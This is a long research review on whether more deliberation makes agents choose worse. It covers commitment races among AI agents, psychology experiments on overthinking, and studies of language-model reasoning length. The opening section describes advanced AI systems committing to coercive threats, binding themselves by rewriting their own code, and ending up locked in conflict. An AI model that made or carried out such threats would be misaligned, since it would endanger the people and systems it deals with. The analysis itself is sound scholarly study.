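One robot's program always insists. If the other robot works this out before choosing, its best reply is to accept 2. A designer who expects rivals to reason like this therefore has a motive to build a robot that insists without looking. But if both designers do so, neither robot gets any charge.

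Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It arises among agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. These agents threaten others when they expect them to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each benefits from committing before it learns about the others' commitments. "Before" refers to the order in which an agent learns and commits, which may differ from chronological order.

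Such agents would do better as a group if they all thought longer before committing, but each one has a reason to stop early. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand, and when they meet years later, they are locked into a war. He responds to the objection that anyone could foresee this by arguing that agents in a hurry may commit before they have learned enough to foresee it.

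Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats, partly because they care about their reputations. Kokotajlo replies that software might bind itself more easily than people can, by altering its own code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He calls his claims strong, vague and weakly held, and is not certain that the problem is big. The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how often real agents would act on it.

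One answer is for an agent to commit to a policy that makes threats unprofitable. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and one of them considers an equal split fair. She can decide beforehand to accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below five in six. The other player would then get just under $5 on average by demanding $6, so asking for $5 is better. The policy works even if she later learns what the other player has decided, because she doesn't reconsider.

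This protects her against opponents who adjust their demands to her policy. But against an opponent who has already committed to demanding $6, she will average about $3.33 instead of the $4 she would get by conceding. She must also choose her policy early, when she knows little. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent's earlier self can't make all the agent's decisions if it hasn't yet thought of some of the possibilities. Kokotajlo compares adopting an updateless policy to making many commitments at once.

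Conditional commitments are more flexible. The two firms could agree that a robot's decision to insist takes effect only after a delay, and lapses if the other robot has also decided to insist. The robots would then split the charge and get 4 each instead of nothing. But a robot could still try to commit itself outside the agreement.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, found a case in which reasoning about a rival helps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are two copies of a program that reads its opponent's code, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. If there were a proof that both will cooperate, both copies would find it and cooperate.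 By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both cooperate.

The reasoning has the same form as in the five-and-ten problem, but here a longer search helps, because programs that stopped too early would both defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that holds for agents with limited memory and computing power, so the result doesn't depend on unlimited thought. Self-fulfilling reasoning can therefore lead to a good or bad result, depending on what the agent does with the proof.

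An agent might also study bargaining in general and settle on a policy before it works out what any particular rival will do. The remedy for a commitment race may therefore be to postpone predicting rivals rather than to think less overall.

### Models that read their own mistakes

Experiments on AI systems have tested simpler ways in which an agent's own reasoning or record can mislead it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn.

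Errors would add up over a long task even at a constant rate, as they do in a long forecast, but Sinha and colleagues found that the rate itself rose as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the rise was not just old errors being carried forward.

To find the cause, the experimenters replaced the models' earlier answers with records containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record had, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were almost perfectly accurate when the record had no mistakes, but they also did worse as the mistakes increased. This is good evidence that the mistakes caused the drop in accuracy, because the experimenters controlled the record themselves. They suggest that a model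 trained to predict how a text continues will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

Reading a record of wrong answers made the models less accurate, especially when they answered without reasoning. More deliberation helped. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

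*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a written count that went up by one at each step, under conditions where they had failed to keep a running total. The running total gives a model more chances to make a mistake because each step requires a lookup and a two-digit addition.

### Checking one's own answer

An agent that rechecks its work can correct mistakes, but it can also spoil correct answers. Suppose a model repairs 30% of its wrong answers when it checks them and spoils 5% of its right ones. If it starts with 60% right, checking raises its score to 69%. If it starts with 90% right, checking lowers its score to 88.5%, because it has more right answers to spoil.

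Jie Huang and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to review their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. On a sample of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. The researchers had told the model to find problems with its answer, which may have encouraged it to change correct ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and developers have since trained models to correct themselves.

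Other results depend on the task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) cites a survey that found benefits from prompted feedback only on certain tasks, and a 2024 study in which performance on planning problems collapsed when models criticised their own plans. The planning study, by Kaya Stechly and colleagues, also found large gains when a reliable outside program checked the plans. The models could therefore benefit from accurate criticism, but their own was often wrong. This makes the result mainly a case of unreliable reasoning, as in the last section, rather than a special harm from thinking about oneself.

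### Forecasting one's own success

An agent deciding whether to start or continue a task needs to know how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

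In a second experiment, the models received nine contracts one at a time. They could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 if they succeeded or lose $1 if they failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything would make nothing on average, and a model that correctly predicted which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing.

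The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but they lost money because the estimates were too high. This links inaccurate self-prediction to bad decisions. The models needed better predictions, and the result doesn't show that they would have done better by making no predictions about themselves.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success as they worked through software tasks with many steps. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The models that reasoned at length predicted their success no better than the others. The models also opened files and ran programs during these tasks, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of thinking from that of new observations.

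Models do have some knowledge of themselves. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a game in which models used their confidence effectively to decide how to act. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Critics reply that models are good at predicting any model similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. For deciding when to stop thinking, the accuracy of these predictions matters more than why models can make them.

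### Agents that model themselves

Any good rule for when to stop thinking needs a self-model, meaning a representation of the agent's own reasoning, abilities or future choices. The delivery robot should run its computation only if the computation is right more than 60% of the time. A robot with no estimate of its own reliability can't apply that rule, although its designer could apply it for the robot. Telling agents not to think about themselves would therefore be bad general advice.

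Building a self-model can also change a system in useful ways. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify pictures or judge film reviews. They also trained some of the networks to predict their own internal activity. The self-predicting networks became simpler by two measures, apparently because a simpler network is easier to predict. Their accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, but rose a little on the film reviews.

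The smallest digit-recognition networks failed at their main task when training gave self-prediction a very high weight. This shows that learning to model oneself can take capacity away from other work. But the networks were not deliberating about what to do, so the failure is an effect of training and not evidence that self-reflection makes a decision worse.

Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, came closer to testing decisions. Small simulated agents looked for food while avoiding predators, and some had added parts that estimated their confidence and predicted their own future states. In a changing environment, agents with these parts ate 0.90 items of food per death, and agents without them ate 1.03. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Misguided self-reflection also can't explain it, because they ignored the added parts, and changing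 the parts' outputs barely affected the agents' choices.

When Xie redesigned the agents so that their decisions depended on self-monitoring, they scored 1.08, not significantly better than agents without it. A network of about the same size with no self-monitoring scored 1.18.

No study seems to have isolated self-modelling as the cause of a worse decision. A test would need to give the same agent the same problems and the same amount of computation, and vary only whether its reasoning included a model of itself. It would also need to vary the model's accuracy, since a self-model could do harm just by being wrong. Research on commitment races would similarly need to compare agents that study their rivals before fixing a policy with agents that study them afterwards.

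## Whether deliberation makes people choose worse

Psychologists have tested directly whether deliberation makes people choose worse, usually by asking some participants to think carefully and others not to. To show that a choice got worse, the experimenter also needs a fixed standard for which option is better, which exists in chess but not for most things people choose in shops.

### Jams, courses and posters

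Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, used expert opinion as their standard. They had 49 college students taste and rate several brands of strawberry jam that trained tasters had already ranked. Some students first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, while the others filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The average correlation with the experts was 0.11 for students who had analysed their reasons and 0.55 for those who hadn't, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

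In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who list reasons base their choice on whatever is easy to put into words, even if it matters little. People who rate every attribute find something good and something bad in each option, so the options start to look alike.

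Experts are a doubtful standard for matters of taste, because a student who comes to prefer a jam that the experts dislike may still enjoy eating it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a changed attitude isn't necessarily worse and may even be better informed. They therefore let each participant choose a poster to take home, and phoned a few weeks later to ask how satisfied they were. The people who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied. This is better evidence of harm than disagreement with experts, because the participants were rating their own satisfaction with posters they had taken home.

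Ap Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden reported a similar result with posters in 2006. But the jam and poster experiments were small, and nobody seems to have published a large preregistered replication of either.

### Less consistent, but is it less accurate?

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, asked whether people who deliberate give the same answer twice. In one experiment, 73 students rated eight paintings, then rated them again about 50 minutes later. Four paintings belong to the Museum of Modern Art in New York and four to the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. The researchers told some students to think hard about each painting and the rest to go by their first impression. On a 50-point scale, the deliberators' ratings changed by an average of 3.8 points between sessions, compared with 3.1 points for the other students.

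The students as a whole rated the good paintings 2.5 points higher than the bad ones. The deliberators' ratings of each kind did not differ significantly from the other students' ratings, so Nordgren and Dijksterhuis concluded that quick judgement brings consistency without any loss of accuracy. Their data are too imprecise to establish this, because the margin of error on the difference between the groups is at least 3 points for each kind of painting, more than the gap between the good paintings and the bad ones.

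They then had 60 students rate jellybeans, and gave one group no instructions about how to decide. That group was about as consistent as the students who went by gut feeling, and the deliberators were less consistent than both groups. This suggests that deliberation lowered consistency, rather than that gut feeling raised it. Kellogg Insight's *The Downside of Deliberating* (2010) describes another of their experiments, in which 90 people rated apartments. Deliberators were less consistent when the descriptions listed nine attributes, but not when they listed three.

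Consistency is a poor measure of quality, because someone who gave every painting the same score would be perfectly consistent but have no basis for choosing one. Deliberation made these ratings more variable, but we can't tell from the experiments whether it also reduced bias. The extra thought was also very brief, with deliberators spending 3.9 seconds on each painting at the first session and the others 2.3. An experiment on four seconds of thought is weak support for Nordgren's advice that house-hunters narrow their options by criteria such as price and then trust their first impressions.

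### Choosing after a distraction

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006), in *On Making the Right Choice*, made the bolder claim that people choose better between complex products if they turn their attention to something else first. Their participants read either 4 or 12 attributes of each of four imaginary cars. Three-quarters of the best car's attributes were good, compared with a quarter of the worst car's. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the rest spent that time solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose afterwards. Those who thought about the cars generally picked the best one when each car had 4 attributes, but did poorly when each had 12. Those who solved anagrams did about equally well in both cases.

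Dijksterhuis and colleagues explain this by saying that conscious attention can handle only a few facts at once, whereas the mind can combine many unconsciously. On their account, the people solving anagrams were still thinking about the cars, so the experiment compares two kinds of thought. Even a solid result would not have shown that less thought is better.

The result wasn't solid, because each group had only 18 to 22 people. The researchers also questioned 27 customers leaving IKEA and 27 leaving a department store, and phoned them a few weeks later. The IKEA customers who had thought more about their purchase were less satisfied with it, while the department store customers who had thought more were more satisfied. This doesn't show that thinking caused the IKEA customers' dissatisfaction, because people who agonise over a sofa may be harder to please or may have faced a harder choice.

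Other psychologists soon had trouble repeating the main finding. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (2008), Acker ran a version of the experiment with 98 Australian students, combined the results with those of 16 other experiments, and found little evidence that distraction helps. Madelijn Strick and colleagues replied in 2011 that the effect is real but appears only under certain conditions, such as when people try to form an overall impression of each option. In *The unconscious thought advantage* (2012), Nieuwenstein and van Rijn tried to meet those conditions in a series of small experiments and still did not find the effect.

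Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, then ran a much larger test under the same conditions. Each of 399 students made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of a word-search puzzle. They chose from four cars or four apartments, each with 12 attributes. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In six earlier experiments by supporters of the theory, the corresponding figures were 31% and 62%.

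Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 published comparisons, including their own. Of these, 45 showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The 12 were among the less precise studies. On average, distraction had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. This fell to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, after the researchers allowed for small studies that had probably gone unpublished because they found no difference. The correction relies on a guess that the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, but the large experiment supports the same conclusion without that assumption.

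Their experiment also directly tested the effect of thinking for longer. Half of the students had to deliberate for three minutes, and the other half could stop when they were ready, which took them 23 seconds on average. The students who had to wait chose the best option 59.4% of the time, and the others 56.9%. The waiting students said they had needed only about 37 seconds, and they may have spent the rest of the time thinking about something else. For most of them, the extra minutes seem to have been wasted but not to have made their choices worse.

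These percentages depend on a crude standard, because the researchers counted every attribute equally. A buyer who cared mainly about safety could sensibly choose a different car and be marked wrong.

### Faces, patterns and skilled movements

Better evidence of harm comes from tasks that people do without being able to explain how. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face in writing. Those people were later 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a line-up. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories (*Registered replication report*, 2014). People who wrote their description 20 minutes after the film picked the robber 16 points less often than people who wrote none. When they wrote it straight after the film, the difference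 was 4 points.

A line-up has a right answer, so the people who wrote descriptions did choose worse. But we can't be sure they remembered the face less well. The robber was in every line-up, so a witness who had only become more cautious and picked no one would also have been wrong.

Psychologists have found similar effects in learning. In artificial grammar experiments, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings fit. They can often do this without being able to state the rules. In some studies, though not all, they do worse if the experimenter tells them to look for the rules. Joseph Williams and colleagues (2013) asked people to sort vehicles into two categories using a rule that worked for most but not all of the vehicles. People who tried to explain each example learned more slowly and made more errors, because explaining led them to look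 for a general rule, which helps when there is one.

Sian Beilock and colleagues (2002) found that experienced golfers putted less accurately when they monitored their swing than when they listened for a particular sound. Experienced footballers dribbled more slowly with their better foot when they paid attention to which side of the foot was touching the ball, but beginners did better when they paid attention to their feet. In a 2004 experiment, Beilock's group found that experienced golfers putted better when told to hurry, while novices did better when told to take their time. Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (2008) asked golfers to spend five minutes describing a putt they had just learned. Skilled golfers who did this then needed about twice as many attempts to relearn the putt as those who had done something else.

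A golfer who watches his swing is not deliberating in the sense used here, because he is already acting and is gathering new observations from his own body. Flegal and Anderson's golfers did think beforehand, but they had already decided what to do, and their execution suffered. Findings in this field also call for caution. In *Reporting bias, not external focus*, Brad McKay and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the large body of research claiming that people move better when they concentrate on a movement's effect than on their own body. Little of the advantage remained after they corrected for selective publication. That research includes many beginners, so it doesn't refute the golf studies, but those studies were small too.

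### Too many options

People may also think badly when they have too many options, a problem psychologists call choice overload. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams in a grocery shop. About 30% of the customers who stopped at the small display bought a jam, compared with 3% at the large one.

Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found that the average effect of offering more options was almost zero, although results varied widely. Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) analysed 99 comparisons and argued that this average conceals real effects in both directions. They found that a large selection was more likely to cause problems when the options were hard to compare or when people didn't know what they wanted. Both papers can be right, because a large selection may harm people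 in those situations without harming people in general.

These experiments mostly measured whether people bought anything and how satisfied or regretful they felt, and seldom whether they picked a worse option. A customer who leaves without jam may have been unable to decide or may not have needed any. A larger selection changes the options as well as the amount of thinking required, so even a reliable effect wouldn't show that the thinking caused the harm.

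### More time in chess and exams

A strong chess program can estimate how good each move was. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared grandmasters' games at slow and fast time limits and found that players made fewer and smaller mistakes when they had more time. Roberta Calderwood and colleagues (1988) had found that time pressure hurt weaker players more than masters, who can recognise many good moves at a glance.

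Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) asked players to think aloud about chess problems, then used a program to compare the first move each player favoured with the one they finally chose. The final move was better on average, for stronger and weaker players and on easy and hard problems. This is close to an ideal test of whether deliberation worsens a choice, because the same person judges the same position before and after thinking, and the program evaluates both moves. Some players must have abandoned a good move for a bad one, but the improvements outweighed the losses.

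A large 2022 analysis by Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and Anthony Strittmatter seems to contradict this, because it found that professional players' faster moves tended to be better. But the players chose how long to think, and people tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly best. The slower moves could therefore have been worse because the positions were harder, even if every extra minute helped.

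The same is true of the exam candidate from earlier in this report, who talks himself out of a correct answer. Justin Kruger and colleagues (2005) looked at the answers that 1,561 psychology students had changed on a multiple-choice exam. About half of the changes were from wrong to right and a quarter were from right to wrong. Some students do make the candidate's mistake, but those who revise an answer gain marks on average. They were presumably changing answers they had come to doubt, so this doesn't mean students should revise answers at random.

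### Where the harm is real

Most of the experiments that found harm changed what people thought about, not just how long they thought. The students who listed reasons for liking a jam and the witnesses who described a face put into words something they could judge without words. When people had more time to think about a problem in their own way, as in chess, they usually did better. The students who had to consider cars and apartments for three minutes did neither better nor worse. The main exception is that experienced golfers putt better in a hurry.

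The line-up studies are the strongest evidence that deliberation can worsen a choice, because a line-up has a right answer and other laboratories have reproduced the effect. Tasks with hidden patterns or rules with exceptions also have right answers, but there is less evidence from them. The poster study suggests that people chose worse, but it needs a larger replication. The jam study shows that preferences changed, but whether they got worse depends on how much one trusts the experts. The painting study shows only that opinions became less stable. The supposed advantage of distraction has failed to replicate, and choice overload is not a general effect.

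### The same tasks given to language models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used this research to look for tasks where written reasoning might make language models do worse. They adapted six tasks on which psychologists had reported that deliberation hurts people, and compared how models did when they answered at once and when they reasoned step by step first. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

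| Task | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string fits a hidden grammar | 87.5% right | 64.4% right |
| Picking a face from five similar ones | 64.0% right | 51.2% right |
| Learning labels for ten vehicles, with exceptions to the rule | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency (one of three sets) | 53.2% right | 93.9% right |
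| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% right | 40% right |
| Choosing the best apartment, when it is clearly best | 80% right | 87% right |

Written reasoning substantially lowered performance on the grammar, face and vehicle tasks. All six models that took the face task scored lower with it, although one of the drops could have been chance. On the grammar task, it hurt most models but made no real difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most widely quoted figure is a drop of 36 percentage points from GPT-4o answering at once to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Liu and colleagues couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the two models.

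The vehicle task shows how the harm came about. One feature predicted the right label for eight vehicles in ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, it soon matched every plate to its label. When it reasoned first, it still got only about eight in ten right after 15 passes, the score it would get by relying on that one feature and ignoring the exceptions. Strong instructions to match the licence plates removed the difference. Reasoning had led the model towards the wrong kind of answer, much as explaining did with Williams's participants.

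Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helped with the apartments because a model can refer back to all the facts, whereas a person has to remember them. But that task comes from Dijksterhuis's work on distraction, and the large replication indicates that deliberation doesn't hurt people's choices there either. If so, there is no difference between people and models to explain. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse on the apartments when it reasoned, but this was because it often failed to give an answer, which is closer to paralysis than to a worse choice.

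Developers have since replaced all of these models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the six tasks on current ones. Newer studies of other tasks have also found that reasoning sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped models with questions about what a speaker really means, but hurt on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result and tests whether reasoning also weakens the social associations that models pick up from text. Reasoning weakened them only in some cases, which suggests that the comparison with human learning has limits.

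*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about other people's beliefs. As with the slow chess moves, harder questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures. But limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so the extra reasoning probably caused some of them.

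## Whether longer reasoning makes language models answer worse

Language models tend to write longer reasoning traces when they get a question wrong than when they get it right. Long reasoning may cause some of the mistakes, but hard questions could explain both the length and the mistakes, as with the slow chess moves. The model may also make a mistake first and then write more as it tries to deal with the consequences.

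Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how the same model would have answered the same question if it had reasoned for more or less time. A single run cannot show this, so researchers compare many runs. Some studies only record how much the model writes, while others set the amount. Only studies that set the amount can show that the length caused the errors.

### Long answers to hard questions

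Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, gave 560 mathematics problems to a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 family without setting the length of its reasoning. Answers that followed longer reasoning were correct less often.

| Length of output | Number of problems | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens | 89 | 71.9% |
| 4,000–8,000 | 159 | 58.5% |
| 8,000–12,000 | 198 | 51.0% |
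| Over 12,000 | 114 | 44.7% |

Differences in difficulty could produce all of this decline. Suppose the model gets 80% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones right, however long it reasons. If 80% of the problems with short outputs are easy, but only 12% of those with the longest outputs are, it will get 72% of the first group and about 45% of the second right. These figures nearly match the top and bottom rows. The real problems with long outputs were also mostly hard, as 78% of those that drew more than 8,000 tokens from the model were from the two hardest of five levels.

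Zhou and colleagues also found that 71% of these long outputs contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and that outputs with such phrases were less accurate. They count this as further evidence of overthinking. But there is more to reconsider when the reasoning has already gone wrong, so the phrases may result from errors rather than cause them.

In another experiment, the researchers controlled how long the model reasoned. They cut it off at a token budget, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, its accuracy rose from 28.2% with a budget of 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

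This is a much better design, but the published figures are inconsistent. The test had 60 questions and the model answered each once per budget, so its score could only change in steps of 1.7 percentage points. The reported fall of 0.9 points is about half a question. The paper also counts 142 changes from wrong to right between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, and 31 from right to wrong. That would be a net gain of 111 correct answers, which is impossible on a 60-question test. The early rise is large and agrees with other studies, but the small decline at the end is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes answers worse.

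### Successes and failures on the same question

One way to account for a question's difficulty is to compare successful and failed attempts at that question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) does this with published records of people and six reasoning models attempting the same tasks. Earlier work on these records found that models tend to produce longer reasoning traces on questions that take people longer.

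In the main task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. On a given puzzle, people who succeeded took about a quarter longer than people who failed, whereas the models' failed attempts had reasoning traces about a quarter longer than their successful ones. The same pattern appeared on a set of short stories that test intuitions about physical and social situations, although the human difference there could be due to chance.

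A task about relations between things was an exception. When Wang analysed the models separately, their successful attempts had longer traces than their failed ones, as people's did. The models' result reversed when Wang analysed them together with people on the 58 questions they shared. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither result is reliable.

The human pattern doesn't show that thinking longer made people succeed, because some of those who failed had given up. On the grid puzzles, the people who failed fastest made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for those who failed slowest. Controlling for the number of changes roughly halved the time difference between success and failure. More motivated participants may also have persisted longer and solved more puzzles.

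The pattern in the models is no better evidence of cause. The records contain only one attempt by each model at each question, so the analysis compares different models. It can allow for some models being wordier than others, but not for a question being easy for one model and hard for another. A model that spots the rule at once will write little and succeed, while one that doesn't spot it will write a lot and fail, and might have failed even if it had stopped sooner. Successes were also rare on the grid puzzles, where QwQ-32B, for example, failed 380 of 400.

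Failed traces differed from successful ones in content as well as length. On the grid puzzles they contained more words of hesitation than successful traces of similar length, and on the relations task they were more repetitive. This suggests that much of the extra text was wasted thought. Wang also cites a study by Ivan Vankov and colleagues (2026), who raised the models' reasoning effort and found little change in accuracy on five of six tasks.

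### Making a model go on

The studies that set the length of a reasoning trace avoid these problems. Niklas Muennighoff's group had improved a model's contest score by adding "Wait" when it was about to stop. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the same method but extended the reasoning much further. It tested three small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on three sets of mathematics problems.

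The smallest model's accuracy on 1,320 school arithmetic problems rose and then fell as it reasoned for longer. It scored 82.2% when it stopped by itself, after an average of 385 tokens, 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, and 70.3% at about 16,000. The fall from the peak amounts to more than 220 extra wrong answers, far too many to be due to chance. The model and the questions stayed the same, so the added reasoning must have caused the fall.

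The experiment shows that forced reasoning can worsen a model's choices, but a model that decides for itself when to stop may rarely reach that point. Tripling the length of its reasoning made the model more accurate on this test, so it had been stopping too early when left alone. Its score was lowest when the experimenters pushed it to about 40 times its usual length. By then its reasoning was full of repeated hints that something was wrong, unlike anything it would normally write. A person whose examiner asked "Are you sure?" dozens of times might also abandon a correct answer.

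Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the variety of the model's answers. In their simplified account, an answer is a point on a line, drawn at random from a bell curve, and the reward for it follows another bell curve. Let *D* be the distance between the centres of the two curves, and let *V* be the sum of their variances. The expected reward is

(1 / √(2πV)) × exp(−D² / 2V).

The expected reward is highest when V = D². If the answers centre on the wrong place, scattering them more widely at first brings some of them closer to the target, but too much scatter sends most of them far away. For example, if *D* is 2 and the reward curve has a standard deviation of 1, the expected reward is 14% of the maximum when the answers don't vary, 30% when their standard deviation is 1.7, and about 10% when it is 10. If the answers are already well centred, any extra scatter lowers the expected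 reward.

To test this, the researchers drew several answers after each "Wait" and measured their variation as entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. On the arithmetic problems, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They conclude that the early gains in accuracy come largely from this added randomness, not from better reasoning.

That conclusion goes too far. A rise from 82% to 87% is a real gain for anyone who uses the answers. More varied answers are also unlikely to have caused it, because an arithmetic problem has one right answer and countless wrong ones, so random changes should make far more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Variety is a better explanation for the later decline, but the measurements show only that it rose as accuracy fell. A model that had lost track of the problem would produce both effects.

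In a more informative comparison, Ghosal and colleagues had the smallest model use up to 16,000 tokens on each arithmetic problem, either in one long trace or in many short attempts. Taking the most common answer from the short attempts scored about 10 points above the model's normal accuracy, while the single long trace scored about 12 points below it. Whether the extra computation helped or hurt therefore depended on how the model used it. Unlike separate attempts, a long trace has to build on its own earlier text, including any mistakes. The study covers only small models and mathematics, and leaves larger models to future work.

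### Tasks built to make longer reasoning fail

Researchers can also ask a model for more reasoning at the start, without interrupting it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this with nine models from several developers in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They used effort settings for OpenAI's models, and token budgets with phrases such as "think harder" for the others. They compared average results at each requested level, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain their findings. They designed the tasks to find cases where more reasoning would hurt.

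The simplest task is counting. A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with extended reasoning. In its reasoning traces, the model would consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers. When the distractions were pieces of code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The statements about probabilities hardly affected OpenAI's o3. On the code version, o3 did better with more reasoning, though its overall accuracy was lower.

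A variant used questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance of containing two who share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on these questions when they reasoned longer. They recognised the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution, although the answer is one. o3 made the same mistake, but became more accurate when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

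In another task, the models predicted 500 students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it answered at once, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, while Qwen3-32B improved and several other models showed no clear trend. Opus 4's error resembles that of the robot that gave full weight to a poor forecast, and the remedy was similar too. When the researchers included 8 or 16 real students' grades in the question, nearly all the models stopped getting worse.

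The last of these tasks used 200 logic puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who has which job, pet or house. When Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning, several models solved more puzzles and most of the others showed no clear trend. They also ran the models without a reasoning budget, had each one answer every puzzle five times, and ranked its five answers by length. Nearly all the models did worse in their longer attempts.

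The researchers conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose the length themselves. A simpler explanation is that the mistakes made the traces longer. The long traces contained a lot of second-guessing, particularly where the model was trying to resolve a contradiction. A contradiction in a solvable puzzle usually means that the solver has already made an error. DeepSeek R1's results on the counting task also fit this explanation. With five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest when it chose the length, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Comparing a model's attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it can't show whether the length or the error came first.

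The results with requested budgets are good evidence that more reasoning can worsen a model's answers. The instruction might have contributed, since telling a model to think harder about two pieces of fruit suggests that the question has a catch. Even then, users who ask for more thought would be causing the harm. But the experiments don't show how common the harm is, because the researchers were looking for cases of it. They found no such decline on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

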